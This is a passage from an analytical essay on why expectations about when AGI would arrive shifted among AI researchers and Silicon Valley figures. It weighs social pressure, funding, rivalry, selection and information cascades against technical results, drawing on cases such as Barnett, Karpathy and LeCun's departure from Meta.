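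Taylor's main example of a mistreated critic was Gary Marcus. Marcus had quoted Yoshua Bengio on the need to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality, and added that he himself had been making the same point since 2012. Other researchers criticized him on Twitter. Taylor thought their replies showed that they cared more about the field's image than about whether Marcus was right.

One of the researchers Taylor had quoted wrote to say that she had taken his words slightly out of context. He considered Marcus a friend and was considerably more skeptical than Marcus that AGI would arrive soon. This weakens the example, because it shows that not all of Marcus's critics were defending short timelines. Taylor apologized and added a note to the essay.

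Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor was using it for people who honestly reported biased reasoning, which describes almost everyone. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticized were professors. Another reader answered that nonprofits and universities also gain when a technology seems dangerous, because people then ask for their advice.

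The most important objection was that long timelines were the respectable view in 2019. One commenter wrote that most AI researchers associated short timelines with hype, and that those who had lived through the AI winters feared another one and regarded long timelines as more scientific. The commenter listed Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Rodney Brooks as prominent researchers who had said AGI was far away. Surveys support this objection, since the typical researcher in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2060.

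Taylor accepted that this would bias people toward mainstream dates, including fairly late ones, and said one could consider it along with the other pressures. But neither she nor her critics could measure which pressure was stronger. We can infer from incentives that people had a reason to shade their opinions, but not how many did so or by how much. Taylor also said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing.

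About six years later, one participant returned to the discussion and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The participant wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives were.

### Who got the grants

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made almost the opposite complaint about funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that long timelines had controlled grants at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, until ChatGPT came out. He took Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, with its median about 30 years away, as the foundation's view, and recalled its staff telling him that roughly this view would determine MIRI's chances of funding. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so he had a stake, but he asked people who knew more to prove him wrong.

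A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley center funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that the foundation's median forecast in 2020 put AGI about 30 years away. But the researcher didn't think this had much effect on grants for technical work. People wanted to prepare for early AGI even if they thought it unlikely, because fewer people would be ready for it and each project could make more difference. The researcher also remembered asking someone at the foundation for an opinion and getting no answer, because the foundation didn't want the people it funded to copy its beliefs.

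Two months after ChatGPT's release, the foundation published a report that implied faster progress. A cynic might suspect it of withholding evidence for short timelines until they became respectable. An engineer who worked on the report replied that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy, a foundation that took early AGI seriously, offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. He said in the same discussion that all the money went to essays that argued for longer timelines or lower risk.

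According to one commenter, roughly two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy said at a private talk in 2018 that they took short timelines seriously, but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They did so for strategic reasons rather than out of embarrassment, because they feared that other groups would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without also hearing that it was dangerous. Public statements from the period may therefore have made short timelines look rarer than they were.

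### Barnett and the moving meaning of "long"

Matthew Barnett gives one of the few first-hand accounts of expecting AGI late. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he wrote that he hadn't meant to become known as "a long AI timelines guy", but had begun to feel that people saw him that way.

An unwanted label does only mild harm, and Barnett's opinions also brought him attention. His offer that April to bet against people with short timelines received 200 points in LessWrong's voting system. When he announced his change of mind, another user asked how many people with long timelines were "still around here", so skeptics on the site may have felt outnumbered. That user then reviewed a detailed forecast of the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with short timelines. The user called the predictions "pretty sane overall" but objected that Kokotajlo had assumed several jumps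 in ability without justifying them. Kokotajlo thanked the user and said the critique might be the best he had received.

LessWrong was also unusual in what it considered a long timeline. Barnett had a reputation there for long timelines, yet he expected advanced AI sooner than most AI researchers did. He moved his median to 2047, while the researchers surveyed that summer had given 2060. The definitions differed, and Barnett's was arguably more demanding.

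In April 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described how much the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had shifted. Her essay, *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls that people once needed strong evidence to suggest that human-level AI might arrive before 2050. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to argue that the chance of it arriving by 2036 was just over 10%. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought AGI might be 10 or 20 years away and wanted to start preparing. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought preparing was a waste of time.

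By 2025, many people who were considered to have long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would once have counted as a short timeline. Someone who had consistently predicted AGI in 2040 would have seemed like an enthusiast to most of Silicon Valley in 2012, but like a skeptic to some of the same people in 2025.

A reader of Toner's essay replied that only people in technology circles had come to expect AGI soon. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed and answered, "not in our lifetimes." The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not have kept up with AI, but thought people in technology might also underestimate how hard physics is. Among those physicists, a person who expected AGI in 2027 would have risked ridicule.

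In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that people in technology circles pick a side in the debate about timelines and "rub it in" when new evidence favors their camp. Ord thinks this is a mistake because nobody knows enough to be confident. His median estimate is 2038 for AI that is doubling the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

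Ord sees many more calls for work that would be useful under very short timelines than under long ones. This could disadvantage people who want to write a book, finish a doctorate or start a research field, all of which take years to have an effect. But people can prefer short-timeline work for strategic rather than social reasons. One reader argued in response to *Broad Timelines* that most people should concentrate on short timelines because they would have more influence if AGI came soon. A funder who agreed could turn down a project whose benefits would come in 2045 without thinking less of the person proposing it.

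### Doubt after GPT-5

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", but that summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described other leaders backing away from the word. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI and build useful technology. Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, both called AGI overhyped.

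One of the main causes was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August. Many people had expected a breakthrough and were disappointed by what seemed like modest improvements. Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularize the term AGI, said the model was impressive but nowhere near AGI, because it couldn't keep learning and had no experience of the world. For a while, doubt was good for business. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, told Goldman that the change was "very healthy", since investors reward companies for results rather than talk of "someday superintelligence".

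People who stopped using the term "AGI" had not necessarily changed their forecasts of when it would arrive. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reports that in October Altman still expected AI to surpass every human specialist by 2030. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, suspected that Altman wanted to avoid regulation, and said it was smarter for companies to talk about AGI "in private with their investors". Executives at Anthropic and DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled", although people disagreed about whether this meant expecting AGI soon or just expecting AI to keep improving.

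### Karpathy and the house parties

That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about ten years away. By AGI he meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. His estimate was partly a feeling based on 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail. He also complained that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, couldn't learn on the job. He called much of their output "slop" and said they had been little help when he wrote an unusual piece of software, because they kept trying to replace his code with more common versions.

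After appearing on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post that his timelines were 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than those at "your neighborhood SF AI house party" or on Twitter, but still optimistic compared with those of a growing number of AI skeptics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the post in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

Taken literally, this means people at the parties expected AGI in one or two years, between late 2026 and late 2027. Mowshowitz thought those parties "must be crazy", since most of the people he followed expected it in 4 to 10 years. Karpathy was joking on social media, so his numbers are weak evidence of what people in San Francisco believed. They are better evidence that a prominent engineer felt that his view differed from those of the people around him, even though he expected AGI by about 2035.

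The reaction was large for such a modest disagreement. The head of a company that tracks prediction markets wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. John Coogan, who hosts a technology talk show, joked that it was time to sell AI stocks and invest in "food, water, shelter, and guns". He also wrote that people in technology were "experiencing whiplash", because the AI pioneer Richard Sutton had called language models a dead end only weeks earlier. Coogan noticed that Karpathy's estimate was close to the one Altman gave in September 2024, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

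Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position of people opposed to hype. He thought ten years might not be enough time to prepare. Karpathy himself said ten years should sound very optimistic.

These reactions give no sign that the interview harmed Karpathy. Many people welcomed it, and Coogan thought it made long-standing skeptics such as LeCun look good. But Karpathy was unusually well protected, because he was famous, ran his own education company, and spoke two months after GPT-5 had made doubt fashionable. An employee of a laboratory raising money on the promise of AGI might have found it harder to say the same thing.

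### LeCun at Meta

LeCun is the usual example of someone who lost a position for doubting AGI. Smith (2025) reported on November 11 that LeCun, who had been at Meta for 12 years, planned to leave and start a company. The next day, Olson (2025) argued in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* that a leading scientist who thinks the industry is chasing the wrong breakthrough won't last long at a company desperate to catch up.

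LeCun's disagreement with Meta was mostly about methods. He thinks language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and wants to build "world models" that would learn how the physical world works. He doesn't doubt that machines can become intelligent. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, an interview with the Financial Times, he traced his career to seeing *2001: A Space Odyssey* when he was eight or nine. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, mentions a joke that cast him as a "non-believer" and says his position was more subtle. The joke suggests that people had mistaken his criticism of language models for doubt about AGI in general.

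LeCun's opinions did conflict with Meta's plans. In the same interview, quoted by The Decoder, he said that many people at the company would probably have liked him to stop telling the world that language models were a dead end. He thought these might include Alexandr Wang, who had become his manager. LeCun refused, saying, "My integrity as a scientist cannot allow me to do this." He called Meta's new recruits "completely LLM-pilled", meaning fully committed to large language models, and said that staying had become "politically difficult".

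LeCun's account is firsthand, but he was guessing at what his colleagues wanted, and he did not say he was ordered to keep quiet. He was also explaining his exit as he started a company based on the opposite approach, so he had a reason to present it as a dispute about science.

Reorganization can explain much of what happened. Meta's Llama 4 language model did badly in 2025, and critics accused its developers of manipulating test results. LeCun said Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*). Meta invested about $15 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, and put Wang, then in his late twenties, above LeCun. Landymore reads the interview as mostly about LeCun's worsening relationship with Zuckerberg and Wang (*Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*).

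The best evidence against belief as the main cause is that Zuckerberg also pushed aside the GenAI group, whose staff believed in language models and built them for a living. According to *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025), most of the people who had developed the original Llama model had also left by June.

FAIR, LeCun's research laboratory, was losing influence before the new team arrived. Goldman reported on June 12 that Meta had increasingly left FAIR out of work on Llama, and that its leader, Joelle Pineau, had announced in April that she was leaving. FAIR pursued research that might take ten years to produce results, but Zuckerberg wanted a competitive product soon. Fortune (2025) noted that the laboratory had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and that LeCun avoided even the term AGI. He had publicly criticized language models for years as Meta's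 chief AI scientist, so his opinions alone can't explain why he left when he did.

Still, strategy and belief are hard to separate completely. Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work because he thought language models were worth billions of dollars, and LeCun didn't. If LeCun had agreed, he might have kept more influence or led the new effort himself. Quartz reports that Meta offered LeCun's title, chief scientist, to a senior OpenAI researcher, who turned it down. LeCun's opinion of language models probably weakened his position once Meta changed direction. None of these accounts suggests that when he expected AGI played a part.

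LeCun lost influence over Meta's products, but he kept his audience after he left the company. In April 2026 he told a standing-room-only crowd that "AI sucks", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He argued that current systems' skill with language fools people into thinking the systems are smart. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching*, a reprint of a New York Times article, presents him as a famous scientist with a warning for the industry. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* covers his appearance at the VivaTech conference in Paris, where he attacked the industry's reliance on a single approach and accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to "essentially make open source illegal".

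### Hiring

Meta's recruiting in 2025 shows how beliefs about AI could affect less famous people. Zuckerberg was calling researchers personally, and Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told Goldman he had heard of offers starting at $2 million a year. Several candidates still chose OpenAI or Anthropic. Goldman writes that loyalty to particular leaders and differing philosophies of AI had made the competition somewhat tribal. Years earlier, Shane Legg had sounded out DeepMind's job applicants about AGI.

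A researcher who expected AGI in 2060 might do badly in such an interview, or might not apply. This is a guess, because no account from a rejected applicant supports it. Das thought people were more "mercenary" than they admitted and cared mainly about money, smart colleagues and products that worked. Employers may also have had a practical reason to overlook a candidate's forecast. Goldman cites estimates that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could build the most advanced language models, so anyone they turned down would be hard to replace.

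Erik Meijer, a former engineering director at Meta, gave a different reason for the company's difficulties. He told Goldman that the best researchers choose prestigious labs and avoid any employer that their peers might see as a "black mark on your resume". Meta had also recently laid off about 3,600 people. A researcher could turn Meta down for these reasons without knowing what anyone there thought about AGI.

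By 2026 "doomer" was the label to avoid in Silicon Valley, according to the journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record. She told Qureshi in June that people used it to mean pessimists who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. She worried that it discouraged young people from careers in making AI safer, although technical safety research had suffered less because scientists like Hinton had spoken up for it.

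People use "doomer" to mock caution, which has little to do with expecting AGI late. Many so-called doomers are worried because they expect AGI very soon. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away and wants to build products quickly would escape the label. Sun's example of what does earn high status was Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all human work. Barnett co-founded it with Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Two of the best-known forecasters with long timelines had started the kind of company that Silicon Valley admired.

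Outside the industry, doubt was often the safer position. Sun said that when she wrote about what AI could do, her editors almost always asked whether it was just marketing. Policymakers in Washington were also dismissive until early 2026, when their constituents' worries made them take AI more seriously.

### Short timelines return in 2026

Karpathy's strongest argument in October 2025 was that agents couldn't yet do the work of an employee. That month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced a related test, the Remote Labor Index. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, then counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

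In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, more than 16 times the earlier score. It reported about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. A freelance project has a clear brief and a finished product, so the test leaves out much of what an employee does over months or years. Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half the projects. But skeptics could no longer say, as they could in 2025, that agents failed at almost all paid work of this kind.

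The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, brought its forecasts forward the same month. It had published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how superhuman AI might arrive in that year. When Forethought published Ord's essay earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, and he gave a 27% chance that it would arrive by 2028. In November the project's forecasters put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They also all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

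The dates for AGI that Karpathy had attributed to San Francisco house parties were now close to a professional forecasting group's dates. A person who still expected AGI in the 2040s had more to explain than a year earlier, and saying so in Silicon Valley probably became more uncomfortable. There is little direct evidence that anyone lost a job, a grant or an invitation over it.

A social penalty is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary loss of credibility. If skeptics predict that agents will fail and the agents succeed, people have good reason to trust those skeptics less. People who had promised AGI in 2025 likewise looked foolish after GPT-5. The penalty would be unfair if people faced it for expecting AGI late even when the evidence supported them, or if they faced it while others who had been just as wrong about early dates did not.

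People with short timelines could also lose credibility. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without dramatic changes, many people will treat the whole idea of early AGI as discredited, because the media reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction rather than an illustration. Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, wrote in the Open Philanthropy discussion that the *AI 2027* team had sacrificed future credibility for short-term attention by choosing that title. Kokotajlo replied that the team had considered other titles and would probably have picked one of them if Yudkowsky had objected in time.

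## What caused the shift: results, money, rivalry or imitation

The simplest explanation of the shift is that the technology improved and people noticed. But AI companies also raised money by promising AGI, feared their rivals, hired people who shared their goals and watched what their peers believed. Any of these could have changed opinion even if the technology had barely improved. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

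| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| Results | People change their minds after technical advances, including people with nothing to sell. Disappointing results push forecasts later. |
| Money | Belief follows funding and is strongest among people raising money. |
| Rivalry | Companies invest while their managers still doubt that AGI is near. |
| Selection | Believers found and staff the laboratories, and few individuals change their minds. |
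| Imitation | People change their minds after others do, and give others' opinions as a reason. |

More than one of these causes could have contributed, and they may explain different things. For example, rivalry could explain why a company bought chips but not why its researchers expected AGI by 2040.

### Investment, compute and belief from 2012 to 2023

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives yearly totals for worldwide corporate investment in AI starting in 2013, including acquisitions, minority stakes, private investments and public share offerings. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) found that the compute used to train new models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The compute column below applies that rate from 2012, so it shows the trend, not each year's largest model. The survey dates are those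 by which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task.

| Year | Corporate AI investment ($ billions) | Training compute (2012 = 1) | Expectations of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No figure | 1 | Most of the industry treats it as fringe |
| 2013 | 14.6 | 4–5 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | 16–25 | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | 64–125 | Sam Altman: probably decades away |
| 2016 | 33.8 | 260–630 | Researchers' survey: 2061 |
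| 2017 | 53.7 | 1,000–3,100 | Ilya Sutskever: 2023 to 2025 at the earliest |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 4,100–16,000 | Microsoft executives doubt a breakthrough is imminent |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 16,000–78,000 | Researchers' survey: 2060 |
| 2020 | 202.5 | 66,000–390,000 | GPT-3 persuades Gwern Branwen |
| 2021 | 337.4 | 260,000–2 million | |
| 2022 | 235.0 | 1–10 million | Researchers' survey: 2060 |
| 2023 | 189.2 | 4–49 million | Researchers' survey: 2047 |

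Individual models fit the compute trend fairly well. Epoch AI measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It estimates that one of the larger networks of December 2012, built to analyze microscope images, used 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over 20 million times as much.

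Total investment and researchers' forecasts did not move together. Investment grew tenfold between 2016 and 2021, but researchers surveyed in summer 2022 predicted almost the same date for human-level AI as those surveyed in 2016. Investment then fell by 44% in two years, and during that time researchers' predicted date became 13 years earlier.

These totals are a crude measure. They include money for driverless cars, financial software and medical products, which have little to do with AGI, and leave out what Google and Microsoft spent on their own laboratories. The company that supplied the data also keeps adding firms to its database, which can raise the figures for particular years.

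But startups working on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, raised $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. This increase coincided with the change in researchers' forecasts. AAU, an association of American research universities, attributes the increase to "the ChatGPT effect". If so, the money and the new forecasts had the same cause.

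Compute grew quickly whether or not forecasts were changing, so its growth alone can't explain why researchers changed their minds in 2023 and not in 2018. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that compute for notable language models grew by as much as ninefold a year from June 2017. Growth at the frontier of AI as a whole slowed around 2018, and by mid-2020 the largest language models had caught up with that frontier. People who followed language models in those years therefore saw faster change than people who followed AI in general, which may be part of why Microsoft's Kevin Scott changed his mind in 2019 and Branwen in 2020, years before most researchers did.

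### Who moved after which results

Several people who changed their minds after technical advances had little to gain from doing so. Branwen, Scott Aaronson and Yoshua Bengio did not work at any of the laboratories when language models surprised them. Kevin Scott had a budget to argue for, but he admitted his earlier mistake in a private email.

Disappointing results provide a second test. If money drove expectations, people with a financial stake should play such results down. But when GPT-5 fell short of expectations in August 2025, several technology leaders backed away from talk of AGI, even though it was a record year for funding. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some of those leaders may have dropped the word and kept their forecasts, but the public mood followed the product's results rather than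 the level of investment.

Results don't fully explain the shift either. Shane Legg formed his forecast around 2000, when there was no impressive system to react to. AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020 were striking advances, but neither changed the forecasts of researchers as a group. Yann LeCun saw the same results as Bengio and drew a different conclusion. An advance apparently changes people's minds only if they see it and had thought it was out of reach.

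### ChatGPT as a partial natural experiment

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 came close to being a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing and leaves most others alone, so that people can see its effect. Developers could already pay to use similar models, and ChatGPT was only modestly more capable, but it enormously increased the number of people who could easily try one.

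ChatGPT had few new abilities, yet it drew a million users in five days, which suggests that people were reacting to more than new abilities. James Gleick's essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* quotes Kevin Roose, then the technology columnist at *The New York Times*, who wrote that it felt different: "Smarter. Weirder. More flexible." OpenAI's staff, who had worked with such models for years, were much less excited.

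The fifteen weeks before GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023 are the most informative, because later reactions could have been to GPT-4 itself, which was a real technical advance. In those weeks, the forecaster Matthew Barnett shortened his timeline and blamed his earlier estimate on not knowing what such models could do. Bengio went from looking for ChatGPT's mistakes to being impressed by it. Both were reacting largely to abilities that had existed for some time, so the greater visibility of those abilities probably explains most of the reaction that winter.

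It explains less of what came afterward. Geoffrey Hinton gave GPT-4 a reasoning puzzle that he hadn't expected it to solve, and Bengio cited GPT-4's reasoning when he gave his new estimate. AI Impacts didn't survey researchers again until October 2023, by which time they had seen both products. Nobody can tell from that survey how much of the 13-year change was due to each.

The experiment is partial for other reasons too. ChatGPT was somewhat better at conversation than the models before it. Developers who had paid to use GPT-3 were probably already more interested in AI than other people. Everyone got ChatGPT at once, so there was no comparison group. A survey that compared people who had used GPT-3 in 2021 with colleagues who hadn't would have been more useful.

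Visibility is also part of the results explanation, because people who shortened their timelines when they finally tried a language model were still responding, belatedly, to what it could do. But after ChatGPT, unlike when access to GPT-3 was private, everyone knew that their colleagues had seen it too, so a person who wanted to talk about AGI at work no longer had to start by persuading people that the subject was serious.

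### Money

The best evidence that money mattered is that company leaders usually gave much earlier dates for human-level AI than other researchers. Sutskever was asking for money in his optimistic email of July 2017. In *Supremacy*, a book about OpenAI and DeepMind, the journalist Parmy Olson writes that AGI was turning from a fringe theory into "a marketable concept" at Microsoft, where it promised a better spreadsheet and smarter software generally.

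Often, though, the belief came before the money. Legg published his forecast of even odds of human-level AI by 2028 when DeepMind was a year old, and kept it after Google bought the company for $650 million. Amodei and his colleagues came to believe in scaling at OpenAI, before they had a company of their own to fund. If investors' money had created these beliefs, the forecasts should have moved earlier as the money arrived. In both cases, the belief helped to attract the money.

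Fundraisers did not always name early dates. When OpenAI's founders announced a $1 billion commitment in 2015, they wrote that it was hard to say when human-level AI might come within reach. At the time, an early date would have hurt their credibility with many of the researchers they wanted to hire. The incentive to sound confident grew as AGI became respectable, so money probably did more to amplify the shift after 2022 than to start it.

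AI Impacts also found little sign that working in industry led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner. But its surveys can't establish whether this was true at the few laboratories trying to build AGI, where the financial stakes were highest.

### Rivalry

Rivalry explains spending better than it explains belief. In late 2012, bidding among several companies more than tripled the price they would pay for Hinton and his students, although the group's network hadn't improved in the meantime. Similarly, Microsoft's executives had recently doubted that AGI was close when the company first invested in OpenAI, and fear of Google's lead was one of its main reasons for investing.

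Google and Amazon also reorganized their AI work in 2023, when both needed to respond to a competitor's product. A manager can fear losing search or cloud customers to a better chatbot even if they think AGI is a century away.

Spending of this kind can still change beliefs later, because it pays for results. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest models has grown 2.4-fold a year and has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Without competition, companies might have waited longer to pay for a model on the scale of GPT-4, and Hinton would not have had one to test.

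Personal rivalries led to new AI labs. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because Google had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements there. Each new lab had to hire staff, obtain chips and justify its existence.

### Selection

Average opinion can change when new people join a field, even if nobody already in it changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people in Silicon Valley work on AI and 50 of them expect AGI soon. If new laboratories then hire 500 newcomers, 400 of whom expect AGI soon, the share who expect it soon rises from 5% to 30%.

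The numbers are invented, but the laboratories did grow in roughly this way. People who took AGI seriously founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Legg raised the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted, and skeptics had less reason to apply. Cost further limited who built frontier models, since someone who thinks larger models lead nowhere is unlikely to raise the money to build one. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) warns that some innovations may become accessible only to the best-funded organizations, and cites Amodei's statement that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year.

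Selection explains the shift well up to about 2020. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed for a second time in 2019 had not moved quickly toward short timelines. Over the same years, OpenAI grew from a newly announced organization into one of the field's most important laboratories.

Selection, meaning a change in who belongs to the field, accounts poorly for the shift in 2023. Researchers' forecasts moved by 13 years in about fourteen months, which is very fast for such a change. AI Impacts surveyed mostly different people each time, so some of the movement could have come from newcomers. But Hinton, Bengio, Barnett and Aaronson all described changing their own minds, which selection can't explain.

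### Information cascades

Imitation can be reasonable, because other people's opinions may reflect something they know. But economists have shown that a group of sensible people can settle on a wrong answer by learning from each other this way. They call this an information cascade.

Suppose people announce one after another whether they think AGI is near. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can hear what earlier speakers concluded but can't see their evidence. Everyone picks the side with more evidence behind it, or follows their own evidence if the sides are tied.

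The first speaker follows their own evidence because they have nothing else. The second does too, because their evidence either agrees with the first speaker's answer or ties with it. If these two speakers give the same answer, the third has two pieces of evidence for it and at most one against. The third speaker should then give that answer too, whatever their own evidence shows, and this starts the cascade. The fourth speaker learns nothing new from the third's answer, so the fourth and everyone after are in the same position as the third.

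The first two speakers are both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the third speaker starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying makes sense for each individual. But it wastes most of the group's evidence, because in a cascade a hundred people can agree based on the evidence of only two. If 101 people had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

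Cascades also break easily. If one new piece of evidence against a wrong cascade becomes public, the next person whose own evidence also contradicts it will find the two sides evenly balanced, and will say what their own evidence suggests. The model could describe a long period of agreement that AGI was far away and a sudden reversal when ChatGPT came out, as well as the enthusiasm that followed.

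This example shows that a cascade is possible but is not evidence that one happened in Silicon Valley. Some people did report being influenced by others. Barnett counted his acquaintances' shorter timelines as a reason to shorten his own, and Bengio said a talk by Hinton changed his view of what would follow human-level AI. Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that social pressure was already distorting people's forecasts.

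But in the cascade model, people can't see each other's evidence. After November 2022 anyone could try ChatGPT for free, and Hinton and Bengio explained their reasons at length. Researchers in the 2023 survey also disagreed widely, whereas in a strong cascade almost everyone gives the same answer. Imitation is more plausible within small circles, such as a company or a group of friends, where people hear the same few opinions repeatedly.

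### How a promise attracts resources

Sociologists who study expectations about technology point out that predicting a breakthrough can help bring it about. The prediction attracts money and talented people, whose work makes the breakthrough more likely. Early progress makes the prediction more believable, which attracts more money. Competitors who doubt the prediction may still feel they have to join in, since they would lose badly if it turned out to be right.

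Moore's law is a standard example of a forecast that was partly a description of the technology and partly a plan. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to use the prediction as a schedule, and each company worked to keep up because it expected the others to.

OpenAI's history followed the same pattern. Its founders promised to pursue AGI, Microsoft paid for a supercomputer, OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, and GPT-3 led more people to think the founders might be right. The sums have grown since then. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, and Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the largest known data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about $35 billion. Altman has said he wants 250 gigawatts of data centers for OpenAI by 2033, at an estimated cost of about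 $10 trillion, according to the journalist Karen Hao. For comparison, New York City uses about 5.5 gigawatts on average.

If this account is right, the choice between money and results as the cause of the shift is partly a false one, because each produced the other. But promises can attract money without leading to the promised results. The Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s also drew funding by promising advanced machine intelligence, and it missed its own goals.

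### AGI as myth, marketing and faith

Some writers think belief in AGI owes much less to evidence than its supporters claim. In MIT Technology Review in October 2025, Heaven compared this belief to a conspiracy theory. He argued that the idea of AGI is too vague to disprove, that the predicted dates for its arrival keep moving, and that it offers believers hidden truths and a hope of transcendence. In his view, the belief also diverts money and talent from more immediate problems and serves the interests of the companies that promote it.

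Heaven is right that a prediction of AGI with no definition and no date can't fail. But some believers made predictions that could fail. Sutskever said in 2017 that AI would completely solve robotics within three years, and he was wrong. Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, a forecast that one outcome can't disprove but that does have a date and a probability. The comparison with a conspiracy theory also concerns how people hold a belief, and people can hold a true belief for poor reasons.

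The AI Now Institute gives money a larger role. It describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so important that it seems to justify any investment or side effect. Progress through larger models favors the few companies that already control the data and computers, so talk of AGI helps protect their position. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have the same effect, because they make flawed products seem immensely powerful.

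This would help explain why the heads of competing laboratories were willing to sign the extinction statement of May 2023. But showing that companies benefit from a belief doesn't show that they adopted it for that reason. The explanation also doesn't account for Bengio, who had no such product to sell and asked laboratories to pause. The institute's better evidence is a survey of AI researchers in which 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. This suggests that confidence was concentrated in the companies that stood to profit, though selection would produce the same pattern.

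Hao, who has reported on AI since 2018 and wrote the book *Empire of AI*, calls the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea". In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she argues that scientists don't agree on what intelligence is, so nobody can say scientifically that AGI is close. She compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires, which combined profit-seeking with an ideology.

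When an interviewer asked whether Altman had come to believe his own marketing, Hao said it was "really hard to figure out" whether he had or had just found the belief politically useful. Hao is one of the few journalists to have had access to OpenAI, so if she couldn't tell Altman's conviction from self-interest, outsiders are unlikely to do so from his public statements.

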